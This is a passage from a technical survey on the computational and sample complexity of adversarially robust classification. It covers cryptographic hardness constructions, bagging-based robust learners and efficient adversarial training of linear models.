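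The next step is to choose k perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space and keep them secret. Along each of them, inputs in class 0 follow A and inputs in class 1 follow B. In the remaining d − k perpendicular directions, both classes are Gaussian. Points in different classes are at least 0.73√k apart, so anyone who knows the secret directions can classify correctly under perturbations of size up to 0.36√k. But in most directions both classes look Gaussian, and even along the secret ones their low-order moments agree. The full construction matches many more moments and blurs the values slightly. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices for the secret directions, and a single average over the data gives almost no information about which choice was used.

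The task so far is hard even without an adversary, so Bubeck and colleagues make ordinary learning easy by adding a coordinate that is 0 for class 0 and a small number ρ for class 1. A linear classifier that uses only this coordinate makes no errors, and standard methods find it quickly. An adversary who can move inputs by more than ρ can erase this difference between the classes, so the learner must rely on the secret directions instead.

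They prove that an SQ algorithm then needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if the answers are exponentially precise. With unlimited time, about d examples are still enough to determine a robust classifier. That classifier can tolerate perturbations of any constant length, or of nearly √(log d) if one accepts a weaker lower bound. These perturbations are relatively small, since typical inputs have length about √d.

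The theorem does not cover methods that use individual examples, such as nearest neighbour. Bubeck and colleagues believe the task is hard for these methods too, but could not prove it. The only problems they knew of that have both exponential statistical query lower bounds and polynomial-time algorithms involve solving linear equations over finite fields.

### A robust signal behind a secret key

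Cryptography can rule out every efficient algorithm, but only under an unproved assumption. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues used a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a random one. In their learning task, one class contains generated strings and the other contains random ones. Anyone who knows the generator's trapdoor, the two prime factors of a large number N, can tell the classes apart. The proof assumes that recognising squares modulo N is hard without these factors.

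They concluded that an efficient classifier could tolerate changes about as large as the inputs themselves. Degwekar and colleagues pointed out that the trapdoor identifies generated strings, but that nobody knows how to use it on strings an adversary has altered. A classifier can try every way of undoing c changed bits, but this takes about dᶜ attempts, which is polynomial only if c is fixed.

Their remedy is an error-correcting code, and it leads to a simpler task. It uses a pseudorandom function F_k, which turns a string into a single bit according to a secret key k. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its values from coin tosses. An input is built as follows:

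1. **Hide the class.** Draw a random string s. For class 0, write s followed by F_k(s). For class 1, write s followed by the opposite bit.
2. **Protect the hidden class.** Encode the result so that it survives some flipped bits. The simplest code writes each bit five times and decodes by majority, so it corrects any two flips. If s = 101 and F_k(s) = 0, the string for class 0 is 1010, which becomes 11111 00000 11111 00000.
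3. **Add a copy of the label.** Put 0 in front for class 0 and 1 in front for class 1.

An ordinary learner only has to read the first bit. Someone with the key can ignore that bit, decode the rest and compare the last bit with F_k(s). This gives the right class after any two flips. With a better code, this classifier tolerates flips in one eighth of the bits.

The adversary sets the front bit to 0 in every input. A learner without the key then has to predict F_k(s) for a new s, and doing so noticeably better than chance would break the pseudorandom function. The string s has to be long, because three-bit strings would soon repeat. The construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Their existence is the minimal assumption in cryptography.

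Suppose the key has 128 bits and a wrong key fits a given example about half the time. After 140 examples, the expected number of wrong keys that fit all of them is 2⁻¹², or about 0.0002. The learner therefore has enough data to identify the key, but would have to search through 2¹²⁸ possibilities to find it.

If one-way functions exist, the task also shows that allowing a fixed error such as 0.1 does not always make robust training easy, even on random data and with every weight trainable. For every key, a ReLU network of polynomial size can compute the robust classifier, with gates like those in the 3-SAT network. By a counting argument like the one above, polynomially many examples are enough for every network with a suitable architecture and a fixed number of digits per weight to have robust empirical risk within 0.1 of its robust risk. The lowest robust empirical risk is 0, so an approximate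 minimiser with ε = 0.1 would have robust risk of at most 0.2 and would predict F_k far better than chance. No efficient algorithm can therefore find such a minimiser if one-way functions exist, although ordinary training on the same data has an obvious solution.

### When the robust classifier itself is too slow

Degwekar and colleagues also replaced F_k with a function g that no efficient program can predict better than chance, even if its programmer knows g. A randomly chosen function almost certainly has this property, because there are far too few short programs to predict all the functions. This version therefore needs no unproved assumption. Once the adversary has erased the front bit, a classifier with unlimited time can still decode the altered input and compute g(s), but no efficient classifier can do noticeably better than guessing.

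On such a task, the classifier that always answers 0 has robust risk 1/2, which is close to the best an efficient classifier can achieve. An approximate minimiser among efficient classifiers is therefore easy to find but useless. If g is random, generating the data may take too long. One-way functions avoid this problem because producing s and g(s) together can be much easier than computing g(s) from a given s.

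The other tasks use random linear codes. Each code is defined by a random table of bits with d columns and d/8 rows, and its codewords are all the strings obtained by adding some of the rows modulo 2. Class 0 consists of random codewords, and class 1 consists of random codewords with every bit flipped. Ordinary learning is easy because the learner can use linear algebra to recover the whole code from a modest number of examples. The learner can then generate new examples of both classes, which is impossible in the task with the secret key.

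When the adversary flips a few random bits, telling the classes apart becomes an instance of Learning Parity with Noise (LPN), the problem of distinguishing noisy codewords of a random code from random strings. Cryptographers believe that LPN is hard on average. Decoding is NP-hard for the worst codes, but nobody has shown that an algorithm for random codes would solve NP-hard problems. A proof that P differs from NP would therefore not establish that this robust learning task is hard.

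Whether an efficient robust classifier exists depends on the amount of noise. If the adversary flips about a tenth of all bits, Degwekar and colleagues conjecture that none exists, even with unlimited time to study the code in advance. If it flips only about 0.1√d bits, whoever creates the task can choose a code that looks random but has a trapdoor that makes efficient robust classification possible.

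The trapdoor is a list of parity checks, each on about √d bits. If a check uses an odd number of bits and gives 0 for every codeword, it gives 1 for every reversed codeword. Suppose there are d such checks and each bit appears in at most √d of them. Then 0.1√d flips can change at most a tenth of the results, so a majority vote still identifies the class. An efficient robust classifier therefore exists, but a learner given only examples cannot find it if LPN is hard at this noise level.

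A similar construction uses Learning with Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations modulo a larger number. Related lattice problems underlie current standards for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. In late 2026 Anthropic published new quantum attacks on two of these standards that an internal version of its model Claude had found. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attacks pose no immediate threat and that three accompanying papers contain results supporting the security of lattice-based systems.

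### Turning hard tasks into cryptography

To address whether a natural task, such as recognising objects in photographs, could also have a robust classifier that is hard to learn, Degwekar and colleagues proved a converse. Suppose that an efficient robust classifier exists, but that some efficient adversary can alter inputs so that no efficient learner classifies them better than chance. Applying this adversary to random inputs from each class produces two distributions. They are very different, because the robust classifier can separate them, but no efficient algorithm with access only to examples can tell them apart. A known theorem turns any such pair of distributions into a one-way function, provided that both are easy to sample.

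They call this a win-win result because either robust learning is feasible or the task yields a new cryptographic tool. Under further conditions, the tool is a weak form of public-key encryption. They would find it "very surprising" if image classification led to cryptography, so they suggest the optimistic reading that natural tasks with robust classifiers also have efficient learning algorithms that nobody has found yet.

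The argument for this reading has a gap because the theorem's definition of hardness requires a single adversary that defeats every efficient learner. PGD and similar attacks do not qualify, since they compute a different perturbation for each network. If every efficiently learned classifier for a task has its own adversarial examples, the theorem does not guarantee a one-way function. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that their strong definition weakens the converse.

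### The Boolean cube

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, proved that a task can be easy to learn but hard to learn robustly. Their proof needs no cryptography, only some class of functions that is hard to PAC-learn. They take such a class on strings of m bits, write each bit 2k + 1 times and append the correct label. The adversary may flip any k bits, with k at least 1.

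Ordinary learning is again trivial, because the last bit is the label. Suppose an efficient algorithm could also learn robustly. It would then give an efficient learner for the original class:

1. Convert each labelled training example to the longer form and run the robust algorithm on the results.
2. To classify a new string, write each bit 2k + 1 times and append a random bit, since the label is unknown.
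3. Output the robust classifier's answer.

The random bit is either correct or one flip away from correct, and a robust classifier has to give the right answer in both cases. An efficient robust learner could therefore be used to learn the original class, which is assumed to be hard, so no such learner exists. This hardness assumption is slightly weaker than the existence of one-way functions. In this simple construction the adversary changes only about one bit in every 2m, but better codes allow a larger fraction.

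The proof works for two definitions of robust risk. The usual one, which robust training also uses, compares the prediction at a perturbed input z with the label of the original input x. The other, which Gourdeau and colleagues prefer, compares that prediction with the correct label of z. The choice of definition matters a great deal for their other results, which concern the number of examples rather than computing time.

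If the data can come from any distribution, letting an adversary flip a single bit makes robust learning impossible under their preferred definition for all but trivial classes. For instance, suppose the first two bits of every input are equal and the label copies one of them. The learner cannot tell from any sample which bit is copied, but the two possible rules disagree once either bit is flipped.

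They then fix the distribution and study monotone conjunctions, which are rules such as "x₁ AND x₄ AND x₇". Under the uniform distribution, a conjunction of 40 variables is true for about one input in a trillion. A learner with a million examples will almost certainly see only the label 0, so it cannot distinguish two such conjunctions that share no variables. But more than half of all inputs have at least 20 of a conjunction's 40 variables set to 1, and an adversary who flips the rest to 1 makes that conjunction true. The two rules then disagree on the altered input, so any classifier mislabels it under one of them.

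If the number of flips grows faster than log d, no learner can robustly learn conjunctions from polynomially many examples. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) strengthens this by showing that the number of examples needed is at least exponential in the number of flips. If the number of flips grows no faster than log d, conjunctions can be learned robustly and efficiently under the uniform distribution and any other in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a constant factor. This is because short conjunctions are true often enough for a learner to identify them exactly, and a few flips rarely make a long one true.

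Under the usual definition, the 40-variable example poses no problem. The classifier that always answers 0 has a robust risk of about one in a trillion, because it disagrees with the label of x only when the conjunction is true before x is perturbed. The logarithmic threshold therefore comes from the stricter definition and does not show that robust training is hard.

### How artificial the hard tasks are

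The computationally hard tasks all combine a problem that is already hard to learn with a shortcut that an adversary can remove. The obvious objection is that real photographs don't consist of a readable label and encrypted content. Bubeck and colleagues called hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and noted that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

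The shortcut is the more realistic part. Ilyas and colleagues hypothesised that adversarial examples arise because real data contain features that predict the label well but change under small perturbations. Ordinary training does not penalise a network for using these features.

The encrypted part fits real images poorly. If it were an accurate model, a learner without the fragile features would do no better than guessing. But in 2018 the best defence on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy under attack that was below 50% but well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. So some of the robust signal in this data set is easy to learn, though the rest may not be.

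Better-behaved data can remove the difficulty. When the inputs follow a log-concave distribution (a family that includes Gaussians), *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives a robust learner for halfspaces that is about as fast as a standard method for ordinary learning. However, robustly fitting a degree-2 polynomial threshold function is NP-hard, so simple models can be hard to learn robustly in the worst case even without a planted secret.

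### Adversaries with limited computing power

Computational limits can also help the defender. Most encryption can be broken in principle and is safe only because attackers lack the time. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs classifiers that are safe in the same sense, because no efficient attacker can find the adversarial examples that exist near most inputs.

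The construction starts from any classifier that is accurate on clean data but easy to attack. Each input x now comes with a short digital signature and the public key that verifies it. An error-correcting code protects the key, so an attacker would have to make too many changes to replace it with their own. The new classifier checks the signature and gives the original classifier's answer if it is valid. Otherwise, it reports tampering. An attacker who changes x therefore has to forge a signature for the altered version. With unlimited time, the attacker can do this by trying every signature, and because signatures are short, the forgery requires few extra changes.

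A different construction works when the classifier must always output a label. Efficient attackers then cause almost no errors, while attackers with unlimited computation cause errors about half the time. Garg and colleagues also prove that any such gap requires problems in NP that are hard on average, so the worst-case hardness of attacking ReLU networks is not enough to protect a classifier.

Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their example is ad hoc. They reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robustness at all, and that a long input can be altered in exponentially many ways, so a similar gap could exist elsewhere. The practical scope still looks narrow, because the protection comes from the signature rather than from anything the classifier has learned. A camera could sign its pictures, but the signature would not protect against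 a sticker put on a road sign before the picture is taken.

*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a barrier for inputs with d independent coordinates. If a classifier has some constant error rate on clean inputs, such as 1%, a polynomial-time attack can raise it to nearly 100% by changing on the order of √d coordinates. Concentration of measure already implied that almost every input lies this close to an error. The new result is an efficient way to find the error, using only queries to the classifier, the true labelling rule and a source of random inputs. The signature construction escapes this attack because a signature depends on the rest of the input, so the coordinates are not independent. The pixels of a photograph are not independent either, so the theorem does not apply to images.

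More recent work directly compares the computing budgets of attackers and defenders. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) let the attacker submit any inputs, not only small perturbations, and let the defender flag suspicious ones. They prove that for every classification task learnable within a suitable budget, at least one side can win if it has roughly quadratically more computation than the other. Either one attack fools all weaker defenders with inputs that don't stand out from natural ones, or there is one published model that every weaker attacker either fails to fool or is flagged for attacking.

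The proof treats the contest as a zero-sum game between small attackers and small defenders. Such a game has a value, and each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes only a few of its small programs. If the value favours the attackers, their mixture is the universal attack, and if it favours the defenders, their mixture provides the test for suspicious inputs. The test requires each input to have only one correct label, so that when two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

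In one example where the attacker wins, each natural input contains a bit, which is also the label, and an encrypted copy of that bit. The attacker submits an encrypted bit alongside an unrelated plain bit, and the correct label is the bit that was encrypted. A defender without the decryption key cannot predict the label better than chance or detect the attack.

For generative tasks, where an input can have many valid answers, Gluch and colleagues construct a case with neither a universal attack nor a safe published model when the advantage is somewhat less than quadratic. A defender can still succeed in this case by doing extra computation after the input arrives.

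## What an efficient robust training routine would be enough for

In ordinary PAC learning, a fast routine for fitting the training data gives a fast learner. If a class has VC dimension v, a member that makes no errors on somewhat more than v/ε random examples probably has error below ε on new ones. Suppose an equally fast routine took any sample and returned a robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM) from the class. That minimiser can still do badly on new examples, however large the sample. But a majority vote of several minimisers, each trained on a random part of the sample, needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

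### A perfect minimiser with high robust risk

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) gives a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even when some member of the class has robust risk 0.

The construction that defeats a learner given n examples uses 3n inputs whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The class has one classifier for each choice of n of these inputs. Each classifier labels one point −1 in the perturbation set of each of its n inputs, and labels everything else +1. No two classifiers label the same point −1. The VC dimension is 1 because labelling two points in all four ways would require a classifier that labels both −1. Every other classifier would then label both +1, so the two points would never receive different labels.

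The data are spread evenly over 2n of the 3n inputs, and every correct label is +1. The classifier that fails on the other n inputs has robust risk 0, but the learner does not know which inputs those are. When n = 2, there are six inputs and 15 classifiers, and the data use four of the inputs. Every classifier fails on two inputs, so if the learner has seen two of the four inputs in the data, a minimiser must fail on two of the four inputs it has not seen. Two of those unseen inputs are in the data, so on average one failure falls there and the robust risk is 1/4.

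The average is at least 1/4 for every n, so for some choice of the 2n inputs, the robust risk is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Montasser and colleagues combine the constructions for all n into one class, still of VC dimension 1, on which proper learners fail at every sample size.

An improper learner could output +1 on every input. A majority vote of any three different classifiers for the same n also works, because no perturbation makes two of them wrong.

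This construction needs very large perturbation sets, since each one must contain a separate point for every classifier that fails there. If U(x) has at most k points, one RERM learns robustly from about (v log k)/ε examples, up to smaller factors, by a bound of Attias and colleagues that Montasser cites. This bound is still large for CIFAR-10 images at radius 8, where log₂ k can be about 12,600. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any neural network class of practical interest behaves like their example. Robust overfitting is consistent with such behaviour but does not establish it.

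### From boosting to bagging

The 2019 paper also gave an improper learner that works for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets. The learner runs the RERM routine on every subset of about v examples. It then uses boosting, which builds a vote one classifier at a time and gives more weight to the perturbations that earlier classifiers got wrong. The final vote is correct on every perturbation of every training example.

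The learner then reduces the vote to about v* classifiers. Here v* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers such that, however they are divided into two groups, some input gets +1 from one group and −1 from the other. Each remaining classifier comes from about v examples, so k ≈ v·v* examples determine the whole vote. The chance that some vote determined by k examples has robust risk above ε but makes no robust error on the other n − k examples is at most nᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. So v·v*/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

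That bound can be exponential in v, because v* can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1. The learner also makes about nᵛ calls to the routine, which is 10³⁰ for v = 10 and n = 1,000.

In August 2026 Montasser replaced this procedure with bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996:

1. Choose a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1.
2. Draw t examples at random, with replacement, from the first t training examples.
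3. Run the RERM routine on them.
4. Repeat these steps a constant times v* + log(1/δ) times, and output the majority vote.

If some member of the class has robust risk 0, then with probability at least 1 − δ the vote's robust risk is at most a constant times (v + log(1/δ))/n. The number of examples needed no longer depends on v* and is within a constant factor of the number needed for ordinary learning. The calls can also run in parallel, which boosting does not allow.

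A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri independently published a variant in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*. Their method, binomial bagging, trains each minimiser on a subset that keeps each example with probability 1/2.

### Why a vote succeeds

An adversary can tailor a perturbation to a single classifier, but to fool a majority vote, the same perturbation has to fool at least half of the classifiers.

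Montasser uses this by fixing a rule φ, before drawing any training data, that replaces each input x with one point φ(x) of U(x). A minimiser with robust loss 0 on its sample is correct at φ(x) for every training input x, so it is an ordinary classifier that fits the altered sample. Its average error on data altered this way is about v/n, up to a logarithmic factor. Montasser then chooses φ(x) to be the perturbation that the largest share of minimisers trained on random samples misclassify. This choice depends on the data distribution but not on any particular sample, so the bound applies. For most inputs, therefore, only a small share of the minimisers misclassify even the worst perturbation.

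Hanneke and Shaeiri give a more elementary proof by counting subsets. Take a sample of n examples on which some member of the class has robust loss 0, and train a minimiser on each of its 2ⁿ subsets. For each example i, let the 2ⁿ⁻¹ minimisers trained without it vote. Call i hard if this vote is wrong at some point zᵢ of U(xᵢ), and let q be the number of hard examples. They show that q is at most 60v, whatever the sample size:

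1. If i is hard, at least half the minimisers trained without it are wrong at zᵢ. That is at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ minimisers.
2. On average, then, a minimiser is wrong at q/4 or more of the q points zᵢ. None is wrong at more than q of them, so at least 1/16 of the minimisers must be wrong at q/5 or more.
3. A class of VC dimension v produces at most (eq/v)ᵛ patterns of right and wrong answers on q points, if q is at least v. Here e is about 2.718. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors therefore comes from at least 2ⁿ/(16(eq/v)ᵛ) subsets.
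4. A minimiser trained on example i is correct everywhere in U(xᵢ), including at zᵢ. Every subset that produces this pattern therefore omits all the examples that the pattern gets wrong. At most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do so.
5. Comparing the two counts gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/v)ᵛ. The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so this is false once q reaches 60v. For v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610.

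A new example is in the same position as one that was left out, so the expected robust risk of the vote is at most 60v/(n + 1). For halfspaces in 10 dimensions, v is 11, so the bound is about 0.7% with 100,000 examples.

Step 1 of the argument fails for a single minimiser because it can be wrong near many examples outside its training set. A minimiser trained on other examples can be wrong at completely different perturbations. The vote is wrong only if the same errors recur across a large share of the subsets, and each of those subsets must omit every example involved.

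Training 2ⁿ minimisers is infeasible, but about v* of them, chosen at random, are enough to estimate each label's share of the votes at every input simultaneously. To guarantee low risk with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri apply their method to about 3n/4 initial segments of the sample, making about v* + log(n/δ) calls to the training routine for each. Montasser's version needs far fewer calls in total.

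For some classes, a single member can replace the majority vote. Suppose that for any finite list of members, some member of the class agrees with the list's majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the list disagree with it. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper learner then needs about v·k log k/ε examples. No finite k works for the class in the 2019 construction, because a large enough collection of its classifiers for the same n has a nearly unanimous vote at every point, but no single member of the class matches that vote everywhere.

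### How many calls are necessary

For halfspaces v* equals v, and for feed-forward networks of threshold units it is at most polynomial in v, so bagging needs a manageable number of calls in both cases. In the worst case v* is exponential in v, and Montasser proved that no method with access to the class only through the routine's outputs can then avoid making exponentially many calls. For every v, there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than v* calls has robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however much data it has.

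The case v = 1, where v* is 3, shows why. For each label and each classifier in the class, there is a point that this classifier gets wrong and all the others get right. Suppose two calls return classifiers 1 and 2, and consider two points:

| Point | Correct label | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Any other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive point that classifier 1 gets wrong | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
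| Negative point that classifier 2 gets wrong | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The two returned classifiers give the same pair of answers at both points, although the points have opposite correct labels. The adversary can usually move a positive test example to the first point or a negative one to the second. A learner that cannot tell the points apart is therefore wrong about half the time, however it combines the two classifiers. A third classifier would be correct at both points, so a vote among all three would be correct too.

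The proof uses a class so large that the routine is unlikely to return the one classifier with robust risk 0. It also uses many copies of the points, each with its own scrambled names, so that the training data contain almost no information about the copy a test example comes from. The learner has no access to the scrambling, so the theorem does not rule out a faster method that uses the structure of a known class.

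### When efficient training gives efficient learning

If v* is polynomial in the size of the problem and some member of the class has robust risk 0, an efficient RERM routine makes robust learning efficient. So any proof that robust learning is infeasible for such a class also shows that the class has no efficient RERM routine.

In the agnostic case, where every member may make some robust errors, Hanneke and Shaeiri show that about (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to come within ε of the best member, which again matches ordinary learning. Their learner uses about two thirds of the data to compute a score, which is the share of minimisers that vote for a label. It then chooses the cut-off that gives the fewest robust errors on the remaining third. A fixed cut-off of 1/2 would ignore how close each vote was.

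Montasser reduces the agnostic case to the realizable one, which adds logarithmic factors. One call to the routine finds the largest part of the sample that some member of the class fits robustly, and boosting then combines several bagged votes trained on that part. Montasser notes that this is efficient only if a member's robust loss can be evaluated efficiently, which is coNP-hard for ReLU networks.

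As described, both agnostic learners seem to need more than a robust training routine. Boosting reweights each example according to whether a whole vote is robustly correct on it, and choosing a cut-off requires the highest or lowest score within U(x). Evaluating a vote over all of U(x) can be much harder than evaluating one of its members. Finding the worst point in a cube is easy for a single halfspace, but finding a point in the cube where most of a long list of halfspaces are wrong is NP-hard in general. The realizable version of bagging avoids this problem because it never evaluates a robust loss.

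### Approximate minimisers and adversarial training

Both theorems assume a deterministic routine that returns exact minimisers. In the realizable case, the proofs require each minimiser to have robust loss 0 on every example in its training subset. An approximate minimiser may have positive robust loss on some of these examples. Step 4 of the counting proof then fails, because a subset can contain example i and still produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ.

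However, a small change to Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic argument covers approximate minimisers. Suppose the routine always returns a member that makes robust errors on at most a fraction η of its training subset. Choose a random subset A by keeping each example with probability 1/2, and count the hard examples i for which the classifier trained on A is wrong at zᵢ:

- Outside A, the average count is at least q/4, because each hard example is left out half the time and the classifier is then wrong at zᵢ with probability at least 1/2.
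- Inside A, the average count is at most ηn/2.
- For a class of VC dimension v, a standard bound limits the average difference between the two counts to a constant C times √(vq).

So q/4 ≤ ηn/2 + C√(vq), which means q is at most 4ηn plus a constant times v. The expected robust risk of the vote is then at most about 4η plus a constant times v/n. If η is 0.01 and the sample is large compared with v, this bound is about 4%. In the agnostic case, the same change adds an error of order η to the guarantee. An approximate minimiser can therefore be enough, provided that its accuracy is measured in the true 0–1 robust loss.

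Adversarial training does not provide that guarantee. PGD gives only a lower bound on the robust loss, so η remains unknown unless a verifier checks the trained network. The term v/n is a larger obstacle. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is typically at least on the order of its number of weights. For a network with ten million weights trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the bound would be far greater than 1, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve their robustness on new data.

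### Starting from an ordinary learner

Since a RERM routine may be unavailable, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, asked whether an ordinary learner could replace it. Suppose every U(x) is a known set of at most k perturbations, and some member of the class has robust risk 0. Their method adds every perturbation of each of the n training examples to the data, with the original label, and boosts the ordinary learner on this larger set. After about log(nk) rounds, the boosted vote classifies the whole larger set correctly, so its robust empirical risk is 0. A second layer of boosting, which uses this procedure as its base learner, ensures low robust risk on new data.

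The method makes about (log n + log k)² calls to the ordinary learner, and the number of examples it needs does not depend on k. Some tasks provably require a number of calls proportional to log k for any fixed accuracy. For a CIFAR-10 image at radius 8, the square of log₂ k is at most about 160 million, but listing all k perturbations is impossible. The proposed alternative is to sample from U(x), with more weight on points that earlier classifiers got wrong. An efficient sampler would make the method practical for large perturbation sets, but it might be as hard to build as a perfect attack.

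This result is consistent with the secret-key task, in which ordinary learning is trivial and robust learning is infeasible. The reduction requires a learner that succeeds on every distribution that some member of the class labels perfectly, and no efficient learner does so for the secret-key functions. If the adversary may change only the front bit, k is 2 and the enlarged data set is twice the original size. But each string appears in that set with both values of the front bit and the same label, so reading the front bit no longer works.

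### Starting from an attack

A learner may also have only an attack and no description of U(x). Montasser and colleagues model a perfect attack as an oracle that takes a classifier and a labelled example, and either returns a perturbation that the classifier gets wrong or correctly reports that none exists. Adversarial training has the same structure but uses an imperfect attack, PGD.

With this oracle, a routine that only fits ordinary data is not enough. Each attack reveals one perturbation, and the routine may correct very little beyond it, so for some tasks, even with VC dimension 1, the learner needs about as many attacks as there are perturbations.

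An online learner does better. It receives examples one at a time and makes at most M mistakes on any sequence that some member of the class labels correctly. The method runs the attack on each training example and passes any successful perturbation to the online learner as a mistake, which can happen at most M times. With probability at least 1 − δ, (2M/ε)·log(M/δ) examples and as many attacks are enough to reach robust risk ε. For OR functions of 100 bits, M is 100, so with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the bound is about 15,200 examples.

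*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) gives a related algorithm that cycles through the training set until the attack finds no more errors. It uses at most about n·M attacks, where M is now the Littlestone dimension, the smallest mistake bound that any online learner can guarantee. The number of examples a second algorithm needs depends only on v and v*. Montasser uses bagging to reduce the number of attacks from exponential in v and v* to polynomial in them, multiplied by the Littlestone dimension.

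All of these guarantees need a finite mistake bound, which some simple classes lack. The class of classifiers that output +1 above some threshold on the real line has VC dimension 1 but no finite mistake bound. An opponent can keep choosing a point inside the interval that still contains the threshold and declare the learner's answer wrong. If the inputs have b binary digits, however, a learner that halves the remaining interval each time makes at most about b mistakes.

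## Linear and quadratic classifiers

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst perturbation of any input, and robust training with a suitable loss is a convex problem. The problem can become hard if training minimises the number of errors instead of a convex loss, or if the model includes products of the inputs.

### The worst perturbation has a formula

A linear classifier labels x by the sign of w·x. (A constant term would not change the argument.) If the correct label y is +1 or −1, the margin y(w·x) is positive exactly when the classifier is right. Suppose an adversary adds a change z of size at most r. The new margin is

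y(w·(x + z)) = y(w·x) + y(w·z).

Only the last term depends on z. Its lowest value is −r‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w, the largest value of w·u over all u of size at most 1. The worst-case margin is therefore y(w·x) − r‖w‖\*.

The dual norm depends on the norm used to measure the change. In the maximum norm, every coordinate may change by up to r. The adversary changes each one by the full r in the harmful direction, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the Euclidean norm, the adversary moves the input straight towards the decision boundary, and the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w.

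Take w = (3, −4), x = (1, 0.5) and y = +1, which gives a margin of 3 − 2 = 1. At radius 0.1:

- **Maximum norm.** The dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the margin falls by 0.7 to 0.3. The worst point is (0.9, 0.6), where w·x is 2.7 − 2.4 = 0.3.
- **Euclidean norm.** The dual norm is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the margin falls by 0.5 to 0.5. The worst point is (0.94, 0.58).

The adversary can change the label once r reaches 1/7 in the maximum norm or 1/5 in the Euclidean norm. The corresponding dual norms are the ℓ1 norm and the Euclidean norm. With d weights of equal size, the ℓ1 norm of the weights is √d times their Euclidean norm, so small changes to every pixel can add up to a large effect.

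### Training with a convex loss

This formula turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimisation. If the loss is a decreasing function h of the margin, the robust empirical risk is the average over the sample of h(yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − r‖w‖\*). The logistic loss, for instance, is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). In the example, it rises from 0.31 to 0.55 in the maximum norm and to 0.47 in the Euclidean norm.

If h is also convex, so is the robust empirical risk, because the average loss is convex in w for any fixed perturbations and the maximum of convex functions is convex. If the weights are restricted to a known range, standard methods can therefore find weights whose risk is within ε of the minimum in time polynomial in the size of the data and log(1/ε). This answers the efficiency question of Bastounis and colleagues positively for linear models.

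Polynomial-time methods for linear adversarial training were slow at first. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) described the optimisation as convex but "still quite inefficient" and called for solvers designed for it. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues developed such solvers in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (2024).

For a linear model and the maximum norm, a single step along the signs of the gradient gives the exact worst perturbation, so the inner problem did not cause the delay, and the extra steps of PGD add nothing. But the sum of absolute weights has a kink wherever a weight is zero. On such functions, the error of plain gradient descent after k steps falls only in proportion to 1/√k.

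For classification, Ribeiro and colleagues add a variable t and minimise the average of h(yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − t), up to a scaling of t, subject to t ≥ r‖w‖\*. Since h is decreasing, the best t is the smallest one allowed, so the solution is the same as before. The new objective is smooth because the kinks appear only in the constraint. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves to the nearest pair (w, t) that satisfies the constraint, which takes time of order d log d for the maximum norm. The error after k steps falls in proportion to 1/k, or 1/k² with momentum. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.0001 takes 100 million steps with the old method, 10,000 with the new one and 100 with momentum.

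For regression with squared error, the robust loss is (|y − w·x| + r‖w‖\*)². Their solver repeatedly runs ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, and adjusts the importance of each example and each weight between runs. In a test predicting a plant trait from the genomes of 504 lines of wheat, it converged in less than 5 minutes, while the general-purpose solver CVXPY had not converged after a day.

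The robust model explained 35% of the variation in the trait, against 38% for Lasso with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The ranges for the two methods overlapped heavily. The robust model needed no tuning, because its radius came from a simulation on the inputs alone. On seven other regression data sets, Ribeiro and colleagues attacked both models with perturbations of up to 0.2. Lasso is not trained against attacks, so unsurprisingly the robust model did better on all seven, though on some only slightly.

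*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the linear theory to kernel methods, which fit a linear model to transformed inputs. In the paper's setting, the adversary perturbs the transformed features, and a small change in these may not correspond to any small change in the original input.

### Counting errors when a perfect classifier exists

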